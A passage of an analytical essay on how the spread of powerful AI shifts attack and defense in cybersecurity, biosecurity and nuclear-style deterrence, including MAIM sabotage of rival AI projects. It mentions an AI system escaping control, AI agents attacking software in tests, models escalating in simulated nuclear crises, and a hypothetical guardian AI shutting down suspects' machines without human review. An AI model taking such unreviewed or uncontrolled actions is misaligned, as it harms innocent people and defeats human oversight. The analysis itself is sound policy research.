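| 1,000 attackers, every fix installed | 90 | 50 | 10 |
| 1,000 attackers, 80% of fixes installed | 92 | 60 | 28 |

Extra attackers matter most when everybody is bad at finding flaws. At x = 0.1, going from one attacker to 1,000 raises the number of open flaws from 9 to 90. At x = 0.9 it adds only one, since a lone attacker already finds nearly everything the defender has missed, though more attackers would still mean more attacks through each open flaw. With more attackers, the number of open flaws also peaks at a much lower x. With ten, the peak is about 72, when x is 0.21. So if there are already many attackers, better tools for everybody help the defender almost from the start, though from a much worse position.

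Finding flaws protects systems only if owners install the fixes. If owners install 80 percent of fixes, a defender who finds all 100 flaws still leaves 20 open. If they install half, better tools on both sides never help the defender against a single attacker. The number of open flaws the attacker has found rises from 9.5 when each side finds 10 percent of the flaws, to 37.5 when each finds half, to 50 when both find all of them.

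Counting open flaws can also make the defender look safer than it is. Suppose a system has 100 flaws, any one of them is enough to break in, and 1,000 attackers between them find them all. A defender with a 99 percent chance of finding each flaw will find all 100 only 37 percent of the time. To find them all 90 percent of the time, it needs a 99.9 percent chance for each flaw. Real networks have several layers of protection, so one flaw is often not enough, but a defender with a high discovery rate may still fail to keep attackers out.

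*Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) models attack and defense over time, with attackers' activity multiplying like cases in an epidemic. In one version, exploitation stays limited only if attackers' activity grows more slowly than both the rate at which defenders discover flaws and the rate at which they patch them. Speeding up the faster of the two defensive steps may therefore do little good. In the paper's numerical example, AI speeds up patching and attacks, discovery becomes the bottleneck, and the expected number of exploits goes from finite to unbounded.

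### When more effort never helps the defender

Garfinkel and Dafoe give four conditions that together guarantee that the defender eventually wins out. Fully protecting a weak point must stop attacks there, a rich enough defender must be able to protect every weak point, and total damage must be close to zero when attacks are stopped at every point. The fourth condition, that attackers can exploit gaps at lower levels of spending, explains why attackers gain first.

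They doubt that missile defense meets these conditions. Suppose each interceptor has a 70 percent chance of destroying its target and the defender fires two at each incoming missile. Then 9 percent of the missiles get through on average. The expected number of hits is 0.9 if the attacker fires 10 missiles and the defender 20 interceptors, and 9 if they fire 100 and 200. The defender takes ten times the damage even though both sides increased their fire by the same factor. A defender with unlimited interceptors might in theory build a solid wall of them around a ship, but the interceptors would get in each other's way.

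Many defenses against terrorism seem closer to missile defense, which has to stop each attack, than to software repair, which can remove a weakness for good. If police stop 91 percent of plots, and still do after the numbers of plots and officers both grow tenfold, ten times as many plots succeed. That can be tolerable if each plot kills a few people. If a single success can start a pandemic, keeping the same ratio of police to plots isn't enough.

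### Whether the balance has ever moved much

In *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes*, Tabarrok (2023) argues from history that we shouldn't expect AI to give attackers or defenders much of an advantage. The cost of computing has fallen by seven orders of magnitude since the 1970s, yet computer viruses have neither disappeared nor taken over the internet. The cost of reading a human genome has fallen by six orders of magnitude without a noticeable change in biological attacks. The share of people who died in war each year between 1400 and 2013 varied a great deal but had almost no long-run trend, although armies went from swords and horses to tanks and aircraft.

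He suggests that this is because attackers are also defenders. Invaders have to hold what they conquer, and hackers have to protect their own computers, so a technology that favours one activity does not give anybody a lasting lead. In *A theory of equilibrium in the offense defense balance*, he adds that defenders respond to new threats. If $10,000 worth of drones could destroy a $10 billion aircraft carrier, the navy would pay for any protection that cost less than the carrier. The navy has this incentive because it owns the ship, but people have less reason to pay for protection against a pandemic, because much of the benefit of one person's vaccine or air filter goes to others who don't pay for it.

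Critics doubted that Tabarrok's measure captures the balance. Ben Stewart replied that cannons ended the advantage of castles, and that machine guns and barbed wire gave defenders a large advantage in the First World War. Deaths in war can stay level through such changes because governments and generals adapt. O'Keefe notes in *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”* that deaths can even rise when defense gets stronger, since wars may then last longer.

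The most damaging reply came from Wei Dai, who observed that somebody who wants to destroy the world with an engineered pathogen is not also a defender. Tabarrok's explanation covers states and criminal gangs, which have something to lose, but not the apocalyptic residual, whose members would accept the destruction of everything they have. If Tabarrok is right about why the balance has been stable, that is a reason to worry more about such attackers.

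The pseudonymous writer Gwern added that a record of past wars can't include weapons that nobody chose to build. Physicists have known for decades how to make nuclear bombs far more destructive than any in today's arsenals, including ones that would leave much of the Earth uninhabitable. Normal governments have no use for them, and fewer than ten have ever been in a position to consider them. Their absence reflects the motives of a handful of states, so it is weak evidence of what thousands of actors would do with the same choice.

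Averages are misleading when a loss is permanent. Another reply to Tabarrok, by the commenter finm, calls this a "risk of ruin": a civilization can fall below a point from which it can't recover, but no level of success makes it permanently safe. If one world loses one person in 10,000 to war every year, and another has no wars but a one-in-10,000 chance each year that a weapon kills everybody, the expected loss per person is the same. After 600 years, there is a 94 percent chance that the weapon has killed nobody and the second world looks much safer. After 10,000 years, the first world would still have people, but there is a 63 percent chance that the second would have none.

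O'Keefe points out that many states have wiped out other societies during a temporary military advantage, and that it didn't help the losers when the balance later recovered. He is writing about a conflict between humanity and an AI system that escapes control, but the point applies to human attackers too. He also notes that no war before 1600 killed more than 100 people per 100,000 of the world's population, and that such wars have happened several times a century since. A reader offered a different explanation, that wars now involve more of the planet at the same time. The reader said the English Civil War killed a larger share of the country's people than the world wars killed of the countries in them, but barely affected the global figure.

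Tabarrok's evidence is a fair reason to doubt predictions that AI will soon make attackers dominant everywhere, but a much weaker reason to expect that no small group will ever get a brief, decisive advantage in one field.

### Why no technology has a balance of its own

The balance between attack and defense depends on the attacker's objective, not only on the technology. The Course Correct, a blog, says the most important misconception about the subject is treating the balance as a property of the technology, as people often do when they call biology "offense-dominant" or vaccines "defensive". An invader who wants half of a mountainous country might have to spend three times as much as the defender. With the same technology, an invader who wants all of it might have to spend only as much as the defender, because a small population can't hold every valley.

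The blog also describes a hypothetical country that builds impenetrable walls against a hostile neighbour. A second neighbour has contagious weapons that it has never dared to use because the disease would spread back across the border. The walls would stop the disease from spreading back, so they make a biological attack more likely. In a real conflict, the effect of a new defense also depends on alliances, threats of retaliation, and which side thinks it would gain by moving first.

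This fits Garfinkel and Dafoe's definition of the offense-defense balance, which is relative to an objective, a form of conflict and a set of actors. They are also cautious about prediction, noting in *Artificial Intelligence, Foresight, and the Offense-Defense Balance* (2019) that most analysts before the First World War failed to see that machine guns and barbed wire favoured the defender, although armies already had both. They think forecasts are more reliable when a technology gives each side more of what it already has, such as more discovered software flaws, than when it introduces a new kind of weapon.

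The critique is strongest for conflicts between states, where each side can be attacker or defender. The Course Correct accepts that for a lone bioterrorist it makes sense to treat everybody else as the defender. That case matters most when many actors hold powerful AI. But the critique still implies that a country that can stop ordinary criminals from breaking into its banks has not shown that it can stop a state from shutting down its power grid, even if both attackers use the same AI model.

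### Finding, fixing and exploiting flaws in 2026

The best evidence that AI can favour defenders comes from Project Glasswing, which gave 13 large American firms early access to Claude Mythos Preview in April and May 2026. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, compared these firms' public disclosures of security flaws with those of Chinese and Russian technology firms, which could not get the model. The firms with access more than doubled their disclosures, each adding about 36 a month. They disclosed about two and a half times as many high-impact flaws and fixed reported flaws as quickly as before.

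Mosk found no sign that publishing more flaws gave attackers more targets. The number of these firms' flaws that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure did not change after the launch. The share exploited fell by 0.9 percentage points, from 1.4 percent, because the firms disclosed more flaws. This is evidence that the firms found many flaws that attackers had not found, but not that attacks became rarer.

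Attackers also had no comparable model during the study. In the 100-flaw example, suppose both sides start by finding 10 percent of the flaws, which leaves 9 open. If a new model raises only the defender's share to 50 percent, 5 are open. If attackers then get an equally good model, 25 are open, unless the defender has reached 90 percent by then, which keeps the number at 5. Barry estimates that open-weight models trail by six to seven months in hacking, so such a lead may last about that long. The benefit depends on how much software defenders can fix in that time, and Glasswing covered only some of the world's software companies.

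Mosk can observe when a company releases a fix but not when its customers install it. Many breaches happen between those two points or don't result from a software flaw. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) cites Verizon's finding that attackers exploited a flaw in 20 percent of breaches, used stolen passwords or other credentials in 22 percent and used phishing (tricking people with fake messages) in 16 percent. The security firm Mandiant, which studies a different set of cases, found that exploited flaws were the most common way in, at 33 percent. Google counted 90 flaws in 2025 that attackers used before a fix existed. But attackers also often exploit flaws that are already public, so AI might help defenders most by shortening the time to a fix.

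That time has to shrink tenfold to keep the risk constant when the number of attackers grows tenfold. Mosk cites research on *zero-days*, flaws that attackers are already using when the public learns of them. These flaws stay unpatched for a median of 9 days and a mean of 34 after someone detects an attack. Suppose each attacker who knows of a flaw tries to use it against a given company about once in 1,000 days. With 10 such attackers, the chance that at least one tries during 9 days of exposure is 9 percent. With 100, it is 59 percent, and the company would need the fix within about 22 hours to bring the chance back to 9 percent.

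A published fix can help attackers, as when GLM-5.3 turned Mozilla's security fixes into working attacks on Firefox. A fix can also fail. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026) tested AI agents that attacked and repaired software with flaws that were not public. The attacker won 115 of the 117 rounds in which the defending agent changed the code. In one round that the researchers examined, the repair stopped the original attack, but the attacker read the new code and found a way around it. The same agents continued from one round to the next, so the rounds were not independent trials, and the result does not mean that 98 percent of repairs fail in general. But it does suggest that counting fixes overstates how many flaws defenders have closed.

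Checking also takes time. According to *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026), a language model can write a plausible but false report of a flaw in seconds, while a human expert may need hours or days to reject it. Attackers can also hide new flaws in what looks like a helpful repair. Research cited in the paper estimates that this costs about a thousandth as much as defending against it, and that automated tools catch only about 62 percent of such attempts. The large firms in Mosk's study handled many extra findings without slowing down, but volunteers who maintain widely used free software have far less capacity.

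Expert surveys are of limited help. Zhang reports that early polling by Potter and colleagues in 2025 pointed to a growing consensus that AI may favour attackers, at least in the short term, but the respondents were forecasting, and the polling predates Glasswing. Zhang also notes that defenders can't fully trust unreliable AI tools in the systems they most need to protect. Bengio and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that it was uncertain whether AI helps attackers or defenders more. They said that defenders in critical sectors have no standard way to check the quality of AI tools, while attackers can use whatever works and accept some failures. Failures matter more to defenders because a hacker who crashes one target can move on to the next, while an operator who damages a hospital's network has harmed what they were trying to protect.

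I think the evidence so far favours defenders who have the best models, enough staff and control over their own software, and favours attackers nearly everywhere else. During the wave of AI-assisted attacks in October 2026, a security firm that helps victims turned customers away because it didn't have enough staff, which is consistent with this view.

### Spread against response in biology

In biology, defenders start later than attackers and have more to do. While a pathogen spreads, they have to notice the outbreak, identify its cause, develop, test and manufacture a vaccine or drug, and give it to billions of people. The Course Correct quotes Amodei as writing that "there is an asymmetry between attack and defense in biology", although he thinks technology could shift the balance towards defense.

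Covid-19 gives a sense of how fast vaccines can be developed. Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, and the American company Moderna and its government partners settled on a vaccine design within days. Britain was the first Western country to authorise a fully tested vaccine, on 2 December, nearly eleven months after the sequence came out. No vaccine had ever been developed faster. In 2021 the G7 countries backed a target of developing vaccines in 100 days.

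Suppose an engineered disease doubled every five days and nobody changed their behaviour. A single case would become about a million in 100 days. If the disease had spread for 30 days before anybody noticed, a vaccine that took 100 days would arrive when there were about 67 million cases. A vaccine that took eleven months would arrive after almost everybody had been exposed. In reality people would stay at home and slow the spread, but every five days that the response took would still roughly double the number of cases, at least early on.

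AI may speed up vaccines less than hoped. Designing a Covid vaccine took days in 2020, so most of the delay came from trials, production and injection. In his reply to Tabarrok, finm raised the possibility of such fixed lags. If attacks get faster while some steps of the defense can't, the attacker gains an advantage even if AI improves both sides' research equally. AI could still shorten trials or find approved drugs that work against the new disease, and detecting an outbreak sooner would help as much as having a vaccine sooner.

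Defense gets harder as more actors hold powerful AI. Tabarrok's essay opens with an imaginary optimist who says "I can just ask my AI to make a vaccine". Chris Said replied that if viruses became easy to create, people might need hundreds of vaccines. Few would agree to take that many, and the immune system limits how well any one vaccine can protect against a broad range of viruses.

It would be better to stop a pathogen before anyone makes it. Companies that make DNA to order can check each order against a list of dangerous sequences and refuse suspicious ones. Tests have exposed weaknesses in this *synthesis screening*. In 2024, MIT researchers reported that they had ordered pieces of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers in an FBI-approved test, and 36 shipped them. In 2025, a team led by Microsoft scientists reported in *Science* that AI tools could redesign toxins on a computer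 so that screening programs often missed them. Updated versions of the programs caught about 97 percent of the designs that seemed most likely to work.

That update is an example of defenders finding a gap first. But screening, like missile defense, stops only a share of attempts. If every supplier uses it and it catches 97 percent, 1,000 attempts produce 30 successes and 100,000 produce 3,000. Keeping the number at 30 with a hundredfold more attempts would mean catching 99.97 percent. Screening also doesn't cover DNA that people make on machines in their own laboratories unless the machines have checks built in. Still, a blocked order may lead the police to somebody who has only started.

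Bengio and colleagues give a reason not to rely on safeguards built into AI tools. A survey of 375 AI tools for biology found that only 3 percent had any. Another study judged that 23 percent of the best-performing tools had a high potential for misuse, and anyone can download 61.5 percent of those in full.

Defenses that work against any airborne pathogen avoid the need to make hundreds of vaccines. One candidate is far-UVC, ultraviolet light with a wavelength of around 222 nanometres, which kills microbes but barely penetrates human skin. In a 2022 experiment in a room-sized chamber, researchers kept releasing bacteria into the air, and ceiling lamps cut live bacteria by about 98 percent within five minutes. Nobody has shown that the lamps reduce infections on that scale among people who live and work under them. The lamps also produce some ozone, and the evidence on decades of exposure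 is limited. Some people also worry about autoimmune problems, and that people exposed to fewer germs would be more vulnerable when one got through.

The formula for epidemics gives a rough idea of how many lamps would be needed. A disease with an R of 3 (each case infects three others) dies out if measures prevent more than two-thirds of infections. If lamps stop 90 percent of infections in the rooms that have them, they can end the outbreak on their own only if those rooms account for more than 74 percent of the infections that would otherwise happen. Homes would probably need lamps too, since people spend hours there with family, often at close range, where lamps may work less well.

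Bengio and colleagues conclude that it is still very uncertain how much AI raises biological risk. They think better biosecurity could probably reduce the risk at least partly, whether or not AI contributes to it, through measures such as cleaner indoor air, antiviral drugs that work against many viruses, disease surveillance and safer laboratories. Because current safeguards on models are limited, they think using AI to detect pathogens and develop vaccines and drugs will likely be a key part of the response. They judge these measures promising, but most are far from the scale needed to stop a pandemic.

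### Which defenses grow with the number of holders

Most new holders would be harmless, and some would help defend everyone else. In software this help can be large, because attackers and defenders use the same skill to find flaws. Suppose that each person independently finds 10 percent of a program's 100 flaws, that defenders share what they find, and that owners install every fix. With one attacker and one defender, attackers know of 9 unfixed flaws on average. That number peaks at 25 with seven of each and falls to 0.5 with fifty of each. Adding attackers and defenders in equal numbers can therefore have the same effect as better tools, helping attackers at first and defenders later.

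Volunteers and freelancers already do this work. Mosk counts about 7,200 outside people and teams who received credit for at least one flaw in 2024, often for a reward. After the Glasswing launch, researchers who had worked only on the 13 firms' code reported 57 percent fewer flaws there and about two and a half times as many in other companies' code. They did not get the new model, but it freed them to search code that nobody else was checking.

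Biology has no close equivalent. If another thousand people learned to make a dangerous virus, some might design drugs or watch for outbreaks, but they wouldn't shorten a clinical trial or build a vaccine factory. Making a pathogen and protecting a population from it also take different skills. The number of potential attackers could therefore grow much faster than the capacity to respond.

Defenses also differ in whether their cost rises with the number of attacks. Once installed, a software fix or a germicidal lamp protects against the thousandth attacker as well as the first. Vaccines, criminal investigations and emergency teams cost more as attacks increase, so those defenses can run out. A society that expects many actors to hold powerful AI would do best to invest in the first kind, but it takes the longest to install. Replacing vulnerable software or cleaning the air in most of the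 world's buildings could take decades, so some people want policies that slow the spread of dangerous capabilities in the meantime.

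## Whether holders deter and police one another

Slowing the spread of dangerous capabilities would be a mistake if the spread made people safer. Some scholars have argued that the spread of nuclear weapons does. A leader who faces armed opponents has good reason to hold back, so p, the yearly chance that one holder causes a catastrophe, might fall as N, the number of holders, rises. In a newer version of the argument, many well-meaning people with strong AI would stop the few who mean harm.

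### Waltz and Sagan on the spread of nuclear weapons

The political scientist Kenneth Waltz made the best-known case that holders deter one another in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (1981). The common view at the time matched the argument about many holders of AI, that more nuclear states mean more danger because each has some small chance of firing its weapons. Waltz thought it odd that people expected an unhappy nuclear future when the past had been peaceful.

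Waltz argued that leaders start conventional wars because they expect to win, or at worst to suffer a distant and limited defeat. Britain and France blundered into the Crimean War in the 1850s expecting an easy victory. Against a nuclear state, a winning attacker can still lose its cities, and retaliation becomes more likely as the attacker gets closer to victory. The calculation is also simple, since a leader who is wondering whether the country would lose two cities or ten has reason enough to stop. A nuclear state can therefore feel secure without conquering territory, which removes one cause of war.

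Waltz argued that a government struggling to survive from month to month rarely starts a nuclear weapons programme, because one takes many years and a capable administration. If a stable state built the weapons and then collapsed, he could not see why a faction fighting for power at home would use them, or on whom.

But he did not claim that more is always better. He expected perhaps ten, twelve or eighteen nuclear states some day and thought it fortunate that they were arriving slowly. He also gave much of the credit for peace to there being only two great powers. With many great powers, he wrote, "Dangers are diffused, responsibilities blurred". He thought a few more nuclear states would do little harm partly because none of them would become a third superpower.

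Scott Sagan replied in "More Will Be Worse", his chapter of a book he wrote with Waltz, also called *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*. Sagan argues that the large military organisations that look after the weapons follow routines, pursue narrow goals and compete internally. A state may therefore act in a crisis in a way that no one in it would choose on reflection, even if its leaders are rational.

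Sagan lists three requirements for stable deterrence. States must not attack a rival that is still building its first nuclear weapons, both sides must be able to retaliate after a surprise attack, and no weapon may go off by accident or without authority. He thinks military officers threaten the first requirement because they are prone to "better now than later" thinking, and because they train to defeat the enemy and leave the aftermath to politicians. Civilian control can restrain them, but many of the states most likely to build nuclear weapons have military governments or weak civilian ones. He writes that outside efforts to strengthen civilian control would work best "precisely where they are least needed". According to The National Interest's *Waltzing to Armageddon?*, he expects India and Pakistan to use nuclear weapons against each other some day.

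Waltz is mostly describing deliberate attacks and Sagan is largely describing mistakes, so each could be right about his own part of p.

### How fast p has to fall

The hazard rate is about N × p, where N is the number of holders and p is the risk from each one. If p depends on N, adding holders lowers the total risk only if p falls faster than 1/N. For example, doubling the number of holders would have to more than halve p.

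So it isn't enough to show that holders become more careful. If N doubles and each holder becomes 30 percent less dangerous, Waltz is right about caution, but the total risk still rises by 40 percent. The economists Intriligator and Brito (1981) built one of the first formal models of this question in *Nuclear proliferation and the probability of nuclear war*. In *Proliferation and the Probability of War*, Brito and Intriligator (1996) warned that a model must predict the size as well as the direction of the change in each state's p to show whether proliferation makes a deliberate nuclear war more or less likely. They thought most models in economics and political science could not do this, and advised caution about the whole formal debate.

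The requirement is stricter if the danger comes from conflicts between pairs of holders. Going from five holders to ten raises the number of pairs from 10 to 45, so the chance of catastrophe per pair has to fall by a factor of more than 4.5 for the total to come down. Going from ten holders to a hundred raises the number of pairs to 4,950, so the chance per pair has to fall by a factor of more than 110.

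Bueno de Mesquita and Riker (1982), in *An Assessment of the Merits of Selective Nuclear Proliferation*, proposed a model in which the total risk of nuclear conflict eventually falls as more states get nuclear weapons. They assumed that a conflict between a nuclear state and a non-nuclear one may become nuclear, while a conflict between two nuclear states is unlikely to, because each fears retaliation. The risk then depends mainly on the number of mixed pairs, meaning pairs in which only one state has nuclear weapons. If there are 200 states, all equally likely to quarrel, and nine are nuclear, there are 1,719 mixed pairs. The number peaks at 10,000 when half the states have nuclear weapons and drops to zero when all of them do.

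As nuclear weapons spread, the risk on this curve rises a great deal before it falls, and it becomes low only if deterrence is nearly perfect. With 200 nuclear states, there are 19,900 pairs of states, and both states in every pair are armed. If a conflict between two nuclear states were even a tenth as likely to turn nuclear as one between a nuclear and a non-nuclear state, that world would be more dangerous than one with nine nuclear states. Bueno de Mesquita and Riker recommended spreading nuclear weapons only to non-nuclear states that face a nuclear rival.

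Brito and Intriligator also thought that accidents were probably the dominant factor. Mutual fear does not keep warning systems from failing, so accidents can undo the gain from deterrence. The next table uses invented numbers. It assumes that the yearly risk of deliberate catastrophe across all holders halves every time N doubles, which is more than Waltz's argument requires, and that each holder has a one-in-10,000 chance per year of causing a catastrophe by accident.

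| Holders | Deliberate | Accidental | Total per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1% | 0.02% | 1.02% |
| 14 | 0.14% | 0.14% | 0.28% |
| 100 | 0.02% | 1% | 1.02% |
| 1,000 | 0.002% | 10% | 10% |

Total risk falls as the number of holders rises to about 14. It is exactly the same with a hundred holders as with two, and beyond a hundred it grows almost in proportion to the number of holders. So Waltz could be right about a dozen nuclear states, but that would not be reassuring about a thousand holders of something else.

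### What the nuclear record can show

The number of nuclear states, N, has stayed much lower than people expected. *The Future of Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Marisa, 1984) reported that many analysts predicted 20 to 30 new nuclear states by the end of the century, and that forecasts from the 1950s and 1960s had been wrong. Nine states have nuclear weapons today. Scarce materials, treaties, inspections and allies' promises of protection helped keep the number low, so the record is mainly evidence that governments can hold N down.

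No state has attacked another with nuclear weapons since 1945. A period of t years without an event rules out rates above 3/t, so these 81 years are compatible with an average of one nuclear war every 27 years. The nuclear states have held weapons for roughly 500 state-years in total, so p could still be as high as 0.6 percent per state per year. The record also can't show whether p fell as N rose, because there were no nuclear wars at any value of N.

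Near misses might be more informative. *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) collects 60 incidents that might have threatened to turn into nuclear war. It does not derive a probability from them, because experts disagree about how close the incidents came, and at least one historian holds that none came close. In one account of the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, American forces were dropping depth charges around a Soviet submarine when its captain ordered his crew to ready a nuclear torpedo, and a fellow officer, Vasili Arkhipov, refused to allow the launch. In another, Arkhipov merely helped to calm the captain, and the submarine was never close to firing.

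Estimates of the risk therefore vary widely. Baum and colleagues describe a 2008 model by Martin Hellman that estimates the yearly chance of a full nuclear war between America and Russia arising from a crisis like the Cuban missile crisis. From the historical record, Hellman put the chance of an event that could start such a crisis at 6 percent a year, and the chance that the event does start one at one in three. He had no data for the last two steps, from crisis to first use of a nuclear weapon and from first use to full-scale war, so he tried values from 10 to 50 percent for each. Multiplying the steps gives 0.02 to 0.5 percent a year, or 2 to 33 percent over 81 years. Lundgren's *What Are the Odds?* (2013), which also counted accidents and escalation from conventional war, put the chance of nuclear war over 66 years of the nuclear age above 50 percent, or more than 1 percent a year.

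The worst nuclear crisis came when only four states had nuclear weapons, and it involved just two of them. Baum and colleagues note that tension raises every part of the risk, because it makes leaders more likely to go to war and to believe a false alarm. This supports Waltz to the extent that the number of nuclear states clearly isn't the main influence on the risk when that number is small. But some measures that strengthen deterrence also make accidents more likely. Keeping missiles ready to launch at short notice makes retaliation more certain, but it leaves less time to discover that an alarm is false. In 1995 Russia mistook a Norwegian scientific rocket for a possible nuclear missile.

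Deterrence can also shift violence to a lower level. *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict* (Trager, 2024) describes the old worry that states with secure nuclear forces will feel safer starting conventional wars. India and Pakistan fought one in 1999, a year after both had tested nuclear weapons.

### What a deterrent threat needs

A threat of punishment deters an attacker only if the victims can find out who attacked, the attacker has something to lose, and there is a target to hit. Suppose an attacker gains G from an attack and would lose L if punished, which happens with probability a. The threat works only if a × L is greater than G. For a government that launches a missile, a is close to 1 and L is the whole country, which is why Waltz could say that even a possibility of retaliation is enough. If the victims have only a one-in-ten chance of identifying the attacker, L has to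 be more than ten times G. For an attacker who expects to die or wants everything destroyed, L is about zero, so the threat fails even if the victims are certain to identify them.

Attacks with the weapons that AI might make cheaper are slow to trace. The FBI needed almost seven years to settle on a suspect for the 2001 anthrax letters. The American and British governments publicly blamed Russia for the NotPetya worm about eight months after it spread.

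Finding a target for retaliation is also hard. A government can threaten a state that shelters terrorists, as the United States did before it overthrew the Taliban in 2001, and this gives other governments a reason to police their own people. Such threats don't help when attackers live in the country they attack. Aum Shinrikyo was based in Japan and carried out its attacks there. Theodore Kaczynski also attacked his own country, as did the sender of the anthrax letters, if the FBI was right.

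Waltz's answer about unstable governments also works less well for AI, because it relied on weapons being hard to build. Building them took years of organised effort, which kept out people who couldn't plan beyond next month, much as a doctorate may keep dangerous people out of virology. A capability that anybody can download has no such filter. It can also reach everyone on the same day, whereas Waltz counted on a slow spread.

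Even between states, AI may resemble the conventional weapons that Waltz thought made war likely. He quoted the strategist Bernard Brodie's remark that weapons can remain useful after newer ones arrive if they don't have to fight weapons of the same kind. An old nuclear missile, for example, can still destroy a city. But AI systems for hacking and for defending networks compete directly with each other, so a lead of a few months may matter, and each side can misjudge who is ahead.

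Governments might also let AI systems advise them in a crisis, or act for them. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), language models, including GPT-5.2 and versions of Claude, played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in simulated crises. In 268 cases where one side took a nuclear-level step and the other's reaction was observable, the opponent backed down only 25 percent of the time. Threats worked mainly when the side making them had already shown that it would follow through. The simulations are poor evidence about real crises because the models had nothing at stake, but they are a reason to doubt that Waltz's frightened and careful leaders would make all the decisions.

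### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, tried to adapt nuclear deterrence to the race to build superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at nearly everything. They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. They expect that any great power would sabotage a rival's project to stop it from gaining permanent dominance, starting with spying and covert cyberattacks and bombing data centres if nothing else worked. If each side knows this, neither has much reason to seek such dominance. The three writers say they are describing a situation that may soon exist between major powers and are not recommending attacks.

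The proposal addresses a real gap in the analogy with nuclear weapons. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) works out when a nuclear first strike pays. Let V be the value of winning, π the chance that the strike disarms the other side, D the damage from retaliation if it doesn't, and I the cost of striking. Striking breaks even when:

V = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

With D at 100 and I at 1, the prize has to be worth about 12 to justify a strike that has a 90 percent chance of working, and 910 if the chance is 10 percent. Submarines that survive a first strike keep π low, so no plausible prize justifies a strike. In a race to superintelligence, nothing similar preserves the loser's ability to retaliate. If the leader succeeds, the loser can no longer hit back, and if the leader loses control of its system, the disaster harms the loser too, even if the loser had shown restraint.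 MAIM restores the threat by having rivals strike before the project succeeds.

Such deterrence depends on seeing the project in time. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that this is harder than the proposal suggests. A missile test is visible from space, but a better training method may exist only in a few people's heads and on one company's servers. MIRI, an institute that favours halting the development of superintelligence by international agreement, adds in *Refining MAIM* that there must also be a recognisable level of progress at which an attack would still prevent superintelligence. If that level is hard to recognise, one side may strike too late, or strike a harmless project.

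Barnett and Scher point out that security has to fall within a narrow range, strong enough to keep terrorists from stealing the model but weak enough to let foreign governments watch the project and sabotage it. They also ask whether a state could keep carrying out sabotage. Waltz had similarly argued that a country can start again after an attack on its young nuclear programme, so the attacker has to be ready to strike again or occupy the country, and he thought both forbiddingly difficult.

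*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that MAIM works only if the main actors already believe in it, and that there may always be someone "who doesn't get the word". According to the paper, any such regime is likely to be temporary, because better chips and methods will make dangerous projects easier to run. It grants that deterrence has some merit, since a delay would give researchers time to solve safety problems and an unrestrained race also carries a risk of war. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply to critics that states will be tempted to sabotage threatening projects anyway, and that the right measures could turn this impulse into a stable arrangement. This is a fair reply to anyone who hopes that great powers will watch each other race without interfering, but it doesn't make the projects any easier to detect.

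None of this would restrain a large number of holders. Two developers can watch each other, but mutual monitoring among ten involves 45 pairs. By the proposal's own account, deterrence works only while rational actors hold the dangerous capabilities and rogue groups don't, so it also includes measures to keep those capabilities from spreading. Someone who runs a published model on a rented server has no project worth attacking. MAIM relies on N staying small, so it can't support the claim that a larger N is safe.

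### Whether good AIs would stop bad ones

Some defenders of open-weight models think that well-intentioned holders would police the others. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, argued in a 2024 essay that if everybody had similar models, governments and institutions with more computing power could keep bad actors in check. On this view, most people would use AI for good purposes, and they would have more machines, money and staff than those who did not.

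The mathematics supports this claim more than its critics usually admit. Suppose that one holder in 1,000 attempts an attack each year, and that each of the others has an independent 1 percent chance of noticing an attempt in time to stop it. With N holders, the chance that nobody notices is about 0.99^N. Attempts grow in proportion to N, but the chance of missing one shrinks exponentially, so beyond a certain point adding holders reduces the expected number of successful attacks. The last column of the table keeps the same assumptions, except that one attempt in ten is invisible to everybody.

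| Holders | Successful attacks if every attempt is visible | Successful attacks if a tenth are invisible |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | One per 111 years | One per 109 years |
| 100 | One per 27 years | One per 23 years |
| 1,000 | One per 23,000 years | One per 10 years |
| 10,000 | Practically none | One per year |

No number of guardians can stop an attempt that none of them can see, so once they catch all the others, the total rises in proportion to N again. The claim therefore depends on how much an attacker can do in private. Even a very capable AI can see very little when a stranger runs an open-weight model on their own computer or grows something in a back room. Guardians could see more if they had access to other people's machines and purchases, but that would amount to mass surveillance. The assumption of independence is also doubtful, because guardians that run on the same few models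 would tend to miss the same things.

Speed also matters, because an attacker chooses when to strike and has to stay ahead only until the damage is done. GPT-6.2 Astra needed a median of 15.4 hours to take over the undefended company network in AISI's test, so a response that starts only when staff arrive in the morning may come too late. A defender with a stronger AI can understand an attack faster, but can't undo the release of a pathogen that is already spreading.

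Guardians could react faster if they did not have to ask permission, but someone would first have to authorise them to act alone. Suppose a million people hold a dangerous capability, ten of them are preparing an attack, and a monitoring system recognises 99 percent of attackers but wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else. It would flag about 10,000 innocent people, so only about one alarm in 1,000 would be real. If people check each alarm, the guardians lose their speed advantage. If the AI shuts down every suspect's machines without review, it attacks about 1,000 innocent people for each guilty one, and some of them may run hospitals. The laws of the United States and many other countries forbid private parties to break into a stranger's computer, even to stop an attack.

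Guardians who can act alone are also holders, so each adds a small chance of launching a damaging strike by mistake. Requiring them to agree first would reduce these mistakes but slow the guardians' response.

Policing by many well-meaning actors already works where they can see misuse, have the right to stop it quickly, and can correct their mistakes. A bank can see every payment through its accounts, block one in seconds, and usually compensate a customer whose payment it wrongly blocked. Email companies filter spam under similar conditions, and one message that gets through does little harm. An attack that somebody prepares at home, with a method nobody else can observe and a result nobody can reverse, meets none of these conditions.

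## Accidents among many developers and deployers

Threats and policing work on people who mean harm, but they do little to prevent a developer's AI system from causing a catastrophe that nobody wanted. Accidents may even make up most of p, because almost any holder can have one, while very few want to kill on a huge scale.

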